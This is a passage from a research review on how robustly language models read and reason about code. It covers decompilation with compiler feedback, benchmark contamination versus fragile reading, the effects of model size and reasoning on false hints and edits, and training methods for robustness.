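The check also doesn't depend on variable names, because the compiler discards them along with comments and layout. The readable and minified versions of `count_even` therefore produce the same instructions. But if a model wrongly starts the loop at 1, the machine code compiled from its guess will contain a 1 where the original has a 0. The model can use this difference to find the error and try again, even without identifying that the function counts even numbers.

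Compiler error messages help models recover code, even though they don't show whether the code behaves correctly. In a smaller experiment by Kohli and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4 31B recovered 47% of C functions correctly in one pass and 59% after one round of these messages.

Bi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, built a system around the full comparison. A small specialised model proposes source code, the system compiles it, and the remaining differences guide the next repair. They tried it on 62 functions from Mirai, a well-known piece of malware:

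| Method | Functions matched exactly, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, one attempt | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.6, up to 20 independent attempts | 12.9 |
| Codex, with a script that reports differences | 4.8 |
| Echo | 35.5 |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used the same GPT-5.6 model and had a script for comparing its work with the original, but it matched only three functions, while the model's single attempts matched five. A gap of two functions means little, but the agent showed no benefit from the script here. Bi and colleagues suspect that it put too little effort into each function because it handled many in one session. The test was also unusually hard because the systems had to guess which compiler settings had produced the malware.

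### Rebuilding commercial games

Hobbyists have used matching decompilation for years to recreate the source code of old video games, so they can modify the games or run them on new machines. *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* (Willison, 2025) quotes a post in which Chris Lewis describes doing this for a Nintendo 64 game. He used the original compiler and settings, which removes one of the difficulties in the Mirai test.

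Language models have transformed this work. On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a site that tracked such projects, announced that it was closing. Its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years, but that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could speed up the process significantly, given guidance and review from people (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). The site closed because the use of AI had broken the community. People were using it to finish others' projects without contributing to them, or rushing out barely working versions of games.

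This is one experienced person's account and includes no success rates. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, a hobbyist's report, gives a success rate of 51% for work with Claude Code on one Game Boy Advance game from 2001, which has unusually large functions. The same author's pipeline had matched 74% of the functions in an earlier benchmark.

The agents evidently use original names when they can find them. Encounter lists several improvements in newer models, including that they are better at searching other resources for symbols and debugging information, which can contain these names.

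The success with games is compatible with the losses in single-pass tests. A model in CodeCrash gives one answer and gets no feedback, while an agent rebuilding a game can misread a function many times and still finish with an exact match. The agents' results are therefore weak evidence of how well they understood the code on first reading. The results also depend on having the finished program to check against, which an agent fixing a bug lacks because the corrected program doesn't exist yet.

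The comparison can't check the names the agent invents, since `count_even` and `sum_odd` would match equally well. Lewis wants a good match to look like code a developer of the time could plausibly have written, but the compiler gives no feedback on whether it does. In Kohli and colleagues' experiment, the round of compiler messages that raised the re-execution rate also made the code less readable, because the model added defensive code to get it to compile.

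## Memorised benchmarks as a rival explanation

If a benchmark's problems or solutions appear in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may memorise some of the answers. An edit makes a problem look less like the memorised version, so accuracy could fall even if the edited code is no harder for the model to analyse. The drop would then reflect lost recall, not a fragile understanding of programs. CRUXEval, Defects4J and SWE-bench are all public, so contamination could affect many of the results so far.

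### Separating lost recall from fragile reading

Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share m of the problems and works out the rest with accuracy a. An edit destroys recall completely, so the model now has to work out every problem, which it does with accuracy b. Then:

- accuracy before the edit = m + (1 − m)a
- accuracy after the edit = b
- loss = m(1 − a) + (a − b)

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a benchmark's problems (m = 0.2) and, without recall, would solve 70% of the original problems (a = 0.7) and 65% of the changed ones (b = 0.65). If the changes prevent all recall, accuracy falls from 76% to 65%. Losing the memorised answers accounts for 6 of those 11 points, and the model's greater difficulty in reading the changed programs accounts for the other 5.

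A model can't remember a problem it has never seen, so m is 0 for new problems and only a − b remains. If lost recall explains the whole drop on a benchmark, editing new problems should cause no drop. If fragile reading explains it, the drop on new problems should be similar.

Memorisation doesn't improve accuracy on problems the model could solve anyway, so a very strong model may have memorised a benchmark and still lose no accuracy when the problems change. The comparison also fails if the new problems are so hard that the model solves few of them, because its accuracy then has little room to fall.

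Another test, also used in *When Names Disappear*, changes only the input. The code looks as familiar as before, but a remembered answer is now wrong, so accuracy should drop if the model was relying on recall. It should not drop if the model works from the code but misreads it when its surface changes, as long as the new input is no harder to trace.

### Old and new repository issues

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen and colleagues first checked what models remembered about SWE-bench Verified. They gave each model an issue's ID and a few pieces of its description, but no code, then revealed more of the description in stages. Human experts searched the model's answers for details that had not yet appeared in the prompt. Every model gave such details for more than 65% of the issues, and recalled parts of the fix or its tests for more than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence because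 the larger one includes naming the right file, which a model that knows the project well might guess.

They then rewrote the issues and repositories at four levels:

- They reworded the issue description.
- They renamed files, modules, classes and functions throughout the repository. In the web framework Django, for example, `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`.
- They reordered the functions and classes within the files that the developers' fix had changed.
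- They rewrote the code near the fix in a different form that behaved the same, bug included.

These are the percentages of issues solved in mini-SWE-agent:

| Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Reworded issue | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Renamed | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Reordered | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Rewritten near the fix | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
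| All four | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

Of the four changes, renaming lowered all three models' scores the most. With all four applied, the models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 issues with the strongest signs of contamination. Its larger loss fits the recall explanation. Running it on the other 200 issues as well would have tested this more directly.

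The main control used 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them with the changes and the same share without them. Chen and colleagues conclude that their changes remove familiar cues and don't make the tasks harder in themselves.

The control is small and covers only one model. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of the issues it had been solving. It solved only about 19 of the new issues, so losing the same proportion would mean losing four or five, which a test of this size could easily fail to detect.

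The increases in actions and input are more convincing evidence. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the new issues. Its input grew by 255% on SWE-bench Verified and by 22% on the new issues. If the changes mainly made repositories harder to read, actions and input should have risen by similar amounts in both sets.

Even so, the agents may have lost familiarity with the project rather than memory of the benchmark. In one Django issue, the agent working on the original code went straight to the folder that defines database models and searched for the method in question. After the renaming, it had to explore the whole repository and took 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same fix. A person who had worked on Django for years would also be slower if someone renamed everything. Such familiarity is useful in real work, unlike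 remembering the fix for a test question. Chen and colleagues found that costs on the new issues rose more in old, widely used repositories, which suggests that familiarity with the project matters even when the issue is new.

Renaming also replaces useful clues with misleading ones. GPT-5.4-mini lost 4.6 points on 144 questions about three other repositories, mostly because of renaming. The original names may simply have helped it find and explain the right code.

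Other comparisons between older and newer problems give conflicting results. De Koning and colleagues found no significant loss on recent bugs, as the recall account predicts. But the agents in *A Jagged Frontier* lost slightly more on SWE-bench Pro, which its makers designed to limit contamination, than on SWE-bench Verified.

### GPT-5.2's near-perfect score

Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models on CRUXEval and changed the inputs and the code in separate experiments. They generated ten new inputs for each of 684 programs by making small changes to the original input. They edited the code by either replacing names or making structural changes such as adding dead code, swapping branches and converting loops. They also tried a reworded prompt that told the model to track types carefully and report any error the program would raise.

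The three commercial models scored as follows, in percent:

| Version | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 99.1 | 96.8 | 99.1 |
| New inputs | 79.6 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Structural edits | 76.4 | 87.9 | 95.8 |
| New names | 75.8 | 93.9 | 98.4 |
| Original problems, reworded prompt | 76.2 | 97.1 | 99.4 |
| New inputs, reworded prompt | 76.0 | 96.9 | 99.3 |

Spiess and colleagues conclude that even frontier models lack robustness. Their most striking evidence is that GPT-5.2's score fell by about 23 points after code edits. But the reworded prompt lowered its score by the same amount on the original programs with the original inputs. A model sensitive only to code changes would not have done worse there. GPT-5.2's 99% score is the result that most needs explaining, because the model scored between 75% and 80% in every other condition.

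#### The reasoning setting

Spiess and colleagues ran the commercial models at their default settings, as many developers do. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the default reasoning effort for GPT-5.2 is "none", and the wording of the prompt matters at that setting. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives "high" as the default for Gemini 3 Pro. Both CRUXEval prompts also told the models to output only the answer. The experiment therefore compared GPT-5.2 answering directly with Gemini reasoning at length, which could explain much of the gap between them.

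Memorisation may also explain why GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, beat GPT-5.2 on every changed version. Spiess and colleagues suggest that compressing the model made it more robust. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 Nano reasoned by default.

GPT-5.2's accuracy depended on the prompt. On a separate set of inputs that made the programs raise errors, it predicted the right error 14.8% of the time with the original prompt, which didn't mention errors, and 80.6% of the time with a prompt that asked for them.

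#### What could produce the 99%

The lack of reasoning can explain a score of about 76%, but not the same model's 99% on the original problems, which recall could explain. OpenAI's page for GPT-5.2 gives a knowledge cutoff of August 31, 2025, well after CRUXEval appeared in 2024, so the model may have seen the problems with their standard prompt and answers.

Recall would have to be remarkably complete, though. GPT-5.2 failed 20.4% of the time on new inputs, compared with 0.9% on the original problems. If memorisation explains this gap and the original problems were as hard as the new inputs, the model must have recalled the answers to about 96% of those it couldn't work out. It must also have failed to recall nearly all of these answers when the instructions changed but the program and input stayed the same.

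Some of the loss with the reworded prompt has another cause. The prompt mentioned errors, so GPT-5.2 sometimes predicted an error when the program would have run normally. This happened in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly. If these mistakes were spread evenly, they would explain only about 4 of the 23 points lost on the original problems.

A difference between runs would also produce this pattern. For instance, GPT-5.2 would score very high on the original problems if it had reasoned only in that run. Spiess and colleagues describe the same default settings throughout, so there is no direct evidence of this. Repeating all six conditions with reasoning off and then with reasoning set to high would help separate the explanations. Counting how often the wrong answers on new inputs match the original outputs would also help. Without such tests, GPT-5.2's drop is poor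 evidence of either fragile reading or recall.

#### Better evidence from the other models

New inputs lowered GPT-5 Nano's score by only 0.2 points, so recall of the original answers can't have contributed much to it. Yet the model lost about 9 points after structural edits and 3 after renaming. Nemotron 14B, an open model trained to reason about code, similarly lost 2.2 points with new inputs and 10.8 after structural edits. Fragile reading, or the extra work that dead code and converted loops create, explains these losses better than memorisation does.

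The new inputs don't seem to have been much harder than the old ones. The 11 open models lost only about 1 point on average with the new inputs, and some did slightly better. Difficulty does depend on the path a program takes, though. Across all 14 models, average accuracy was 58.5% on runs with at most one decision, such as a loop or `if` test, and 33.7% on runs with more than 27.

Gemini 3 Pro may have memorised CRUXEval even though its scores stayed steady. It could evidently work out almost every answer, so its scores would have looked the same even if the program changes had stopped it from recalling memorised answers.

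### Changing what the program does

A semantics-preserving edit leaves the remembered answer correct, so it can't reveal whether a model is still giving that answer from memory. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models with small edits that change the output. In `count_even`, for example, changing `== 0` to `== 1` changes the result for [1, 2, 4] from 2 to 1. A model that still answers 2 is probably relying on what such a function usually does. The researchers call this error reversion.

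Each edit changed one operator, keyword or number. When several edits were possible, the researchers chose the one that least changed which lines ran, so that the edited program would be about as hard to trace as the original.

They used three kinds of program: common list functions written by GPT-4o, list programs generated at random from a set of simple operations, and contest solutions from LeetCode. They split the LeetCode problems into those from before and after the models' training cutoffs. The models that were not trained to reason received an instruction to work step by step. For two of these models, the results in percent were:

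| Programs | DeepSeek-Coder 33B, original | Changed | Old answer given | GPT-4o, original | Changed | Old answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common functions | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 |
| Random programs | 45.8 | 45.5 | 7.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 0.2 |
| LeetCode, before cutoff | 46.8 | 24.0 | 29.8 | 91.2 | 77.9 | 12.2 |
| LeetCode, after cutoff | 34.5 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 89.4 | 79.6 | 8.6 |

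DeepSeek-Coder scored 91.7% on the original common functions but gave the old answer for more than half of the changed ones, so it can't have been following the code closely. The change made no difference to its accuracy on the random programs, which it had almost certainly never seen. The reasoning model o3-mini scored at least 98.5% on every kind of program, changed or not, and essentially never gave the old answer.

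The models may have reverted because they relied on descriptive names, rather than because they recalled particular programs. The common functions had names such as `binary_search`, which became misleading when the behaviour changed. The random programs had names like `f1` and `v1`, which suggest no particular answer. Replacing the names in the common functions with placeholders before changing their behaviour would separate the two explanations.

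The LeetCode results also show the limits of using new problems as a control. GPT-4o still lost 9.8 points on changed programs from after its training cutoff, although it couldn't have memorised those solutions. Yang and colleagues suggest that new code contains the same common patterns as older code, so a problem that was never in the training data can still look familiar enough for the model to give a standard answer.

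Models also seem to recognise familiar code even when this doesn't affect their accuracy. Another experiment showed them the original and changed versions together and asked them to choose the one they were more confident about, with no hint that one had been changed. o3-mini chose the original 97.4% of the time on the common functions, but about half the time on the random programs.

### How much familiarity survives renaming

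The recall account assumes that an edit disrupts a model's memory of the original. *How Do Semantically Equivalent Code Transformations Impact Membership Inference on LLMs* (Yang, Velasco et al., 2025) provides some direct evidence. It studies membership inference, which tries to determine whether a piece of code was in a model's training data. The simplest method checks how well the model predicts the code, since models usually predict text they were trained on better than other text.

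The researchers trained eight models further on either original Java files or files changed by one of 23 kinds of edit. They then ran the membership test with the original files. A score of 100% means the test separates training code from other code perfectly, and guessing scores 50%.

For most of the models, renaming variables to random strings weakened the test for detecting training code more than any other edit did. The largest drop was for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, where the test's score fell from 95.4% to 85.2%, while the model's accuracy at completing code fell by only 0.6 points. Someone who trained on code they had no right to use could therefore make this harder to detect by renaming the variables. Combining all the edits did not weaken the test any further.

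These results only partly support the recall account. Renaming weakened the trace of the training code, but 85.2% is still far above guessing. A renamed benchmark such as ClassEval-Obf may therefore remain partly familiar to a model that trained on the original. However, the experiment tested the reverse case, with renamed code in training and original code in the test.

The score fell by less than 1.6 points for the two largest models, which have 7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to the edits. But these two also made only two passes over the training data, while most of the others made three or more, so size may not be the reason.

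In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tried to measure memorisation by how sensitive models are to edits. They made small changes to prompts from 19 benchmarks and recorded the sharpest drop in eight models' performance. They treat a sharp drop as a sign of memorisation, but acknowledge that a model may also fail because it never learned to solve that kind of problem. Defects4J scored lower on this measure than other repair benchmarks, which they take as a sign that models are not relying heavily on memory there. De Koning and colleagues had suspected that models do rely heavily on memory, after testing newer models on bugs from the same collection.

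*Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) assumes the reverse, that a model's predictions stay more stable under small edits to code it was trained on. Both assumptions could hold, but for edits of different sizes. A well-memorised program may still be recognisable after one unused variable is added, but not after every name is changed.

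## Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models usually write better code, but they may also rely more on the way code is usually written. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* with a task in which the usual code is wrong. In some model families, the larger models did worse.

### Swapped built-in functions

Python has built-in functions, such as `len`, which counts the items in a list, and `sum`, which adds them up. A program can swap their names, as the first line does here:

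```python
len, sum = sum, len

def count_even(numbers):
    """Return how many of the numbers are even."""
    return sum([n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0])
```

Given [1, 2, 4], this function correctly returns 2, because `sum` now counts items. The more natural ending, which uses `len` instead of `sum`, would return 6, the total of the even numbers.

Here the model has to write the misleading names itself, whereas in a plain renaming it receives a finished program with the new names already in it. These are also Python's own names rather than ones a programmer chose, so almost all the code a model has seen uses them in their ordinary sense.

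Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions from GitHub and added a line above each that swapped two of the built-ins it used. They then measured the probability each model assigned to the original function body, which the swap had made wrong, and to a version with the two names exchanged to match.

Every model preferred the wrong body every time, so accuracy was zero at every size. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, the larger models favoured the wrong body more strongly. The CodeGen models, which were trained on code, showed little trend with size, and the larger of two Codex models favoured the wrong body less strongly than the smaller.

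Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow patterns of words and that greater size alone won't fix this. But their test was harsh, because the wrong bodies were real code from public repositories, which the larger models may have memorised more thoroughly. The test also compared probabilities, which gave the models no chance to work out the effect of the swap.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed chat models both versions and asked them to pick the correct one. Random guessing would score 50%. Two Claude models scored between 10% and 18%, and the larger one did better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below 4%.

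Those were the newest models in the study, so its results describe models from 2023 and earlier. A later experiment suggests that a model trained to reason can handle a similar conflict. When Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues changed familiar functions so that the usual answer was wrong, o3-mini still scored at least 98.5%. That task is easier in one respect, because the model only had to read the unusual code, not write it.

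### Size within model families

CodeCrash, the output prediction benchmark with misleading edits, allows a comparison of models from the same family. Lam and colleagues combined the losses into one average for each model. The combined structural edits count for half of it, false hints for a quarter, and false comments and false print statements for an eighth each. These are some of the results for direct answering:

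| Model | Original, % right | Points lost | Share of score lost, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5 | 8.1 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.9 | 10.4 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.7 | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6 | 16.1 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.4 | 14.7 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.1 | 13.5 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.8 | 15.6 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o | 68.8 | 12.5 | 18.4 |

Larger models lost a smaller share of their scores in every family except Gemini. The pattern is weaker in percentage points. The smallest of the three Llama models lost the fewest points, partly because it had fewer right answers to begin with.

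Larger size also helped more against some edits than others. With false hints, Qwen2.5 14B lost 14.2% of its score, while the 72B version lost 25.2%. Size isn't the only thing that matters, since Llama 3.3 70B lost 16.4% overall, while the older Llama 3.1 70B lost 20.4%.

All these models date from 2024, but there is some newer evidence that stronger models cope better. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) tested models that first restored obfuscated code to a more readable form and then worked from their own version. This was more favourable for stronger models and tended to harm weaker ones. The paper attributes the difference to stronger models tolerating changes in how code is presented, but they may also just be better at restoring it.

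### What writing out the steps changes

Suppose `count_even` contains the false comment `# The return value is 3`, and the input is again [1, 2, 4]. A model that answers directly has to produce the result without writing any intermediate steps, and it can copy the 3 from the comment. A model that writes a chain of thought can record that `count` starts at 0, stays at 0 after the number 1, becomes 1 after the 2 and becomes 2 after the 4. Each step depends only on the previous value and a line or two of code. By the time the model has to answer, it has already written 2, which contradicts the comment.

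If this is how chain of thought helps, it should help most against false hints. It did. These are the average losses of the 17 models:

| Edit | Points lost, direct | Points lost, chain of thought | Share lost, direct, % | Share lost, chain of thought, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined structural edits | 14.0 | 10.7 | 24.6 | 14.6 |
| False comments | 13.5 | 11.0 | 24.1 | 14.9 |
| False print statements | 13.3 | 14.6 | 23.6 | 19.6 |
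| One false hint | 11.1 | 4.6 | 19.7 | 6.2 |
| Weighted average | 13.1 | 10.1 | 23.2 | 13.7 |

The improvement looks smaller in points than as a fall from about 23% to 14%. Chain of thought also raised accuracy on the original programs, so the same number of lost points became a smaller share of the score. GPT-4o improved greatly on either measure, with its loss falling from 18% of its score to 4%, or from 12.5 points to 3.9. But Qwen2.5 14B lost more points with chain of thought (19.3) than without it (14.7).

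Print statements with false messages lowered the models' scores more when the models wrote out their steps. Lam and colleagues found that models often copied the messages into their reasoning. A faithful trace of the program has to include them, since printing is part of what the program does, so the trace mixes false claims with true steps.

A model can write out correct steps and still not use them in its answer. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traced a function correctly until its result reached 4, then answered 3, the value given in a false hint. DeepSeek-V3 made a different mistake, misreading the structure of a program full of garbage code without any false statement to mislead it. It identified several pieces of dead code, but then treated a working line as part of a loop that never runs.

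### Reasoning models and false hints

The three reasoning models in CodeCrash coped with false print statements nearly as well as with the combined structural edits. False hints were another matter. These are the LiveCodeBench results, with the average length of the reasoning in tokens:

| Model | Original, % right | Loss, false comments | Loss, false prints | Loss, false hint | Tokens, original | Tokens, false hint |
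|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 19.6 | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 28.4 | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1,518 | 3,713 |

At high effort, o3-mini solved every original problem but only 71.6% of those with a false hint. GPT-4o, an older model with an ordinary chain of thought, got 94.8% of the same hinted problems right. More reasoning made o3-mini better at dismissing generic false comments but worse at dismissing a specific wrong answer.

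Cut-off answers might explain part of o3-mini's 28-point loss, because Lam and colleagues limited it to 20,000 tokens and at least one hinted run reached the limit. But the average was 3,767 tokens, so at most 19% of the runs can have reached the limit, even if the others used none, and this can't explain the whole loss. Lam and colleagues think these models tend to treat comments as authoritative, and that o3-mini's extra reasoning amplified the confusion. That fits o3-mini, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote far more when it saw a hint, almost always kept the right answer.

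#### When the reasoning doesn't stop

On 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench problems, a false hint sent QwQ-32B into a loop of more than 32,000 tokens. In one case that Lam and colleagues followed in detail, the function returned −1, but the hint, written as a comment, gave 12. QwQ worked out −1 and confirmed it without mentioning the hint. It then mentioned the comment and expressed doubt about its answer. It retraced the program several more times, got −1 each time, and then searched for combinations of numbers that add up to 12. It wrote that it was confused and repeated "Hmm" more than 12,000 times, until the run was cut off.

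Lam and colleagues describe this as a failure to resolve a contradiction, because QwQ generated attempts to justify the hint without dropping its own result. Such cases were rare. With false hints, QwQ got only about five fewer LiveCodeBench problems right, though the four runaway traces could account for most of that drop.

#### Reasoning and size compared

Spiess and colleagues' CRUXEval experiment also tested some models alongside versions of them with added training in reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.9% on the original programs, and the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 66.1%. Structural edits lowered the first model's score by 3.3 points and the second's by 4.5, while renaming lowered them by 3.3 and 4.9. The training greatly improved accuracy but did not reduce the number of points lost, although the losses were slightly smaller as a share of the score.

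Whether a model reasons may also matter more than its size, which would explain why GPT-5 Nano beat GPT-5.2 on edited programs. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers, models released before GPT-5.1 reason at medium effort by default. That would include GPT-5 Nano, while GPT-5.2 does not reason by default. Spiess and colleagues did not vary reasoning effort, so this explanation is an inference.

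### The price in tokens

A model can remain accurate on edited code but become more expensive to use because it reasons for longer. A single false hint made DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on LiveCodeBench 2.9 times as long, while its accuracy barely changed. Similarly, when coding agents worked in whole repositories, costs rose more consistently than success rates fell.

An ordinary chain of thought doesn't adjust this way. As Lam and colleagues added more false comments to CRUXEval programs, QwQ's average rose from 1,391 tokens to 1,814, while Qwen2.5-72B's chain of thought fell from 295 to 275. Lam and colleagues suggest that Qwen sometimes reached a conclusion before analysing the code enough. With false comments at every possible place, Qwen lost 6.0 points and QwQ lost 3.1.

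Longer reasoning doesn't always help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports an experiment that put irrelevant Python code into simple counting questions and varied how long the models reasoned. With longer reasoning, Claude models and Qwen3-32B became less accurate, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 stayed about the same, and OpenAI's o-series models improved, though from lower scores. The task only requires a model to ignore the code, not to understand it. Still, the results show that o3-mini's trouble at high effort doesn't apply to OpenAI's models or long reasoning in general.

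CodeCrash tested three reasoning models, all dating from early 2025 or before. It found the 28-point loss and the runaway traces in that generation, and a current model may handle a false hint quite differently.

### When a benchmark is nearly solved

Reasoning models score close to 100% on the original problems in both CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench, which makes a small drop after an edit hard to interpret. The problems may be so easy that a model can solve them even when an edit makes them considerably harder. A large drop, such as o3-mini's, is still easy to see.

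Suppose a model has a 0.05% chance of a mistake at each step of a program, that any mistake makes the final answer wrong, and that an edit doubles this chance. On a program that takes 10 steps, accuracy falls from 99.5% to 99.0%, which would be hard to distinguish from random variation. On a program that takes 1,000 steps, it falls from 61% to 37%, even though the edit has the same effect on each step.

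Requiring several right answers about each program can make an easy benchmark more demanding. On the original CRUXEval inputs, GPT-5 Nano was only about 2 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. When Spiess and colleagues counted only the programs for which a model got every tested input right, GPT-5 Nano scored 82.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 97.2%, a gap of more than 14 points.

A robustness test built on longer programs could detect losses in accuracy that CRUXEval can't. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, even GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning set to high, failed on almost a quarter of the longer runs. That failure rate alone doesn't measure robustness, which requires comparing a model's results on each program with its results on an edited version.

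Other benchmarks cover more than a program's final output. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) reviews several that test whether a model can predict which lines will run, which line comes next or what value a variable holds partway through. One of them, CoRE, checks whether a model reasons consistently about different programs that do the same thing. The paper's own benchmark, SWE-FLUX, tests reasoning about the behaviour of code in whole repositories.

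These tests make sense only if the model can't run the program. *Codoku* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, working as an agent in OpenCode, solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks (800 predicting inputs and 800 predicting outputs) in less than five minutes each. An agent can execute the code, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it could have followed the code by reading it.

Getting better at predicting a program's output also doesn't necessarily make a model better at other programming tasks. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment from Meta in which training an 8-billion-parameter model on records of running Python programs raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, the model scored 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.6% when it was trained without those records.

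## Training models to ignore changes that do not matter

Telling a model to ignore comments, or simplifying a formula before the model reads it, leaves the model unchanged. Researchers have also tried to train models to give the same answer for equivalent programs. The four main methods all date from 2022 or earlier, and newer work mostly builds on them.

### Adding altered copies

The simplest method is data augmentation. Researchers take a training example with a known answer, apply an edit that shouldn't affect the answer, and train a model on both versions. If the task is to name a function from its body, the `for` and `while` versions of `count_even` would both have the answer `count_even`, so the type of loop wouldn't help the model predict the name.

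Adding altered copies of programs to the training data doesn't always help. In *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, Jain, Jain and colleagues (2020) did this while training small models from scratch. The score for predicting function names fell from 16.9 to 15.7 out of 100, and two models that predicted variable types lost about 1.5 points each. The researchers suggest that the altered programs made the training data less like the real code in the test. Another possible cause is that one of their edits dropped random lines, which can change what a program does.

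### Training against the worst variant

Adversarial training uses the variants that the current model finds hardest. In the notation of the attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the goal is to find the weights w that minimise

average over all (x, y) of [ max L(w, q(x), y), over all q in Q^k ]

where L is again the loss on program x, with right answer y, after the edits q. The maximum inside the brackets is an attack, and the minimum outside is ordinary training. In practice the two alternate:

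1. Search for edits that raise the model's loss on some training programs.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on those edited programs.
3. Search again, because other edits may now be more harmful.

Suppose a model's loss is 0.2 on `count_even`, 0.5 on the `while` version and 2.0 on a version with dead code. Adversarial training uses the version with the highest loss, so it starts with the dead-code version and switches to the `while` version only once that has the higher loss.

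Ramakrishnan and colleagues report significant gains in robustness. The method takes a lot of computation because every round of training includes an attack. It also does not guarantee robustness, since the attack may miss the worst variant.

### Matching equivalent programs

Contrastive learning doesn't need examples with known answers. In ContraCode, Jain and colleagues took 1.8 million JavaScript methods and made up to 20 variants of each, with edits such as renaming variables and removing dead code. Training then works like this:

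1. A model called an encoder turns one variant into a list of numbers, q.
2. A slowly updated copy of the encoder does the same for another variant of the same method, giving k⁺, and for variants of over 100,000 other methods, each giving a k⁻.
3. Training adjusts the encoder to make q more similar to k⁺ and less similar to every k⁻.

The loss is

−log [ exp(q·k⁺/t) / (exp(q·k⁺/t) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/t)) ]

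q·k multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so a higher value means greater similarity. The fraction is the probability of picking the right match, and t controls how strongly differences in similarity affect that probability.

For example, let q stand for `count_even`, let t be 1, and suppose there are only two other functions. One adds up odd numbers and so looks much like `count_even`, while the other reverses a piece of text:

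| | Similarity to `f(var1)` version | Similarity to odd-number function | Similarity to text function | Probability of right match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 0 | 24% | 1.41 |
| After training | 3 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 0.17 |

Jain and colleagues tested whether the encoder could tell that two programs by different people solve the same problem. The score is the chance that it rates a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching pair, so guessing scores 50%. An attacker could replace one program in each pair with the most harmful of 4 or 16 variants:

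| Training method | Original | Worst of 4 | Worst of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden words | 74.0 | 25.8 | 4.5 |
| ContraCode | 75.7 | 65.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 79.4 | 37.8 | 10.1 |

Combining the methods gave the best score on the original programs but lost most of ContraCode's robustness. The attack used the same kinds of edit as the training, so the test gives little evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar edits.

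### Restoring the original

The fourth method gives a model altered code and trains it to recover the original. Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues (2021), in *DOBF*, used this for pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. They replaced names with symbols such as `FUNC_0` and `VAR_0`, and the model had to supply the missing names. *AdaptivePaste* (2022), which uses DOBF for comparison, describes the output as a list with an entry for each symbol. For `count_even`, it could look like this:

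```
FUNC_0 count_even | VAR_0 numbers | VAR_1 count | VAR_2 number
```

With every name hidden, the model has to infer the name `count_even` from the operations. DOBF improved on earlier methods by up to 12.2% in translation between programming languages and by 5.3% in code search. *NatGen* (2022) goes further. It rewrites code into an unnatural form and trains the model to regenerate the developers' whole version. It beat the previous best results in code generation, translation and bug fixing. These gains are on ordinary tasks, so they don't show how well the models cope with edits.

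### Pretraining on obfuscated code

In *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended DOBF's idea to models that write code. They made about 55 million pairs of original and obfuscated files in seven languages, mainly by replacing names. The model learned to translate in both directions and to predict the code itself, whereas DOBF learns only from the list of names.

They trained models of the same size on the same total amount of text. These are the percentages of problems solved by the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, on ReCode's edited prompts and on ordinary problems in five languages:

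| Training | ReCode, layout | ReCode, syntax | ReCode, function name | Ordinary problems |
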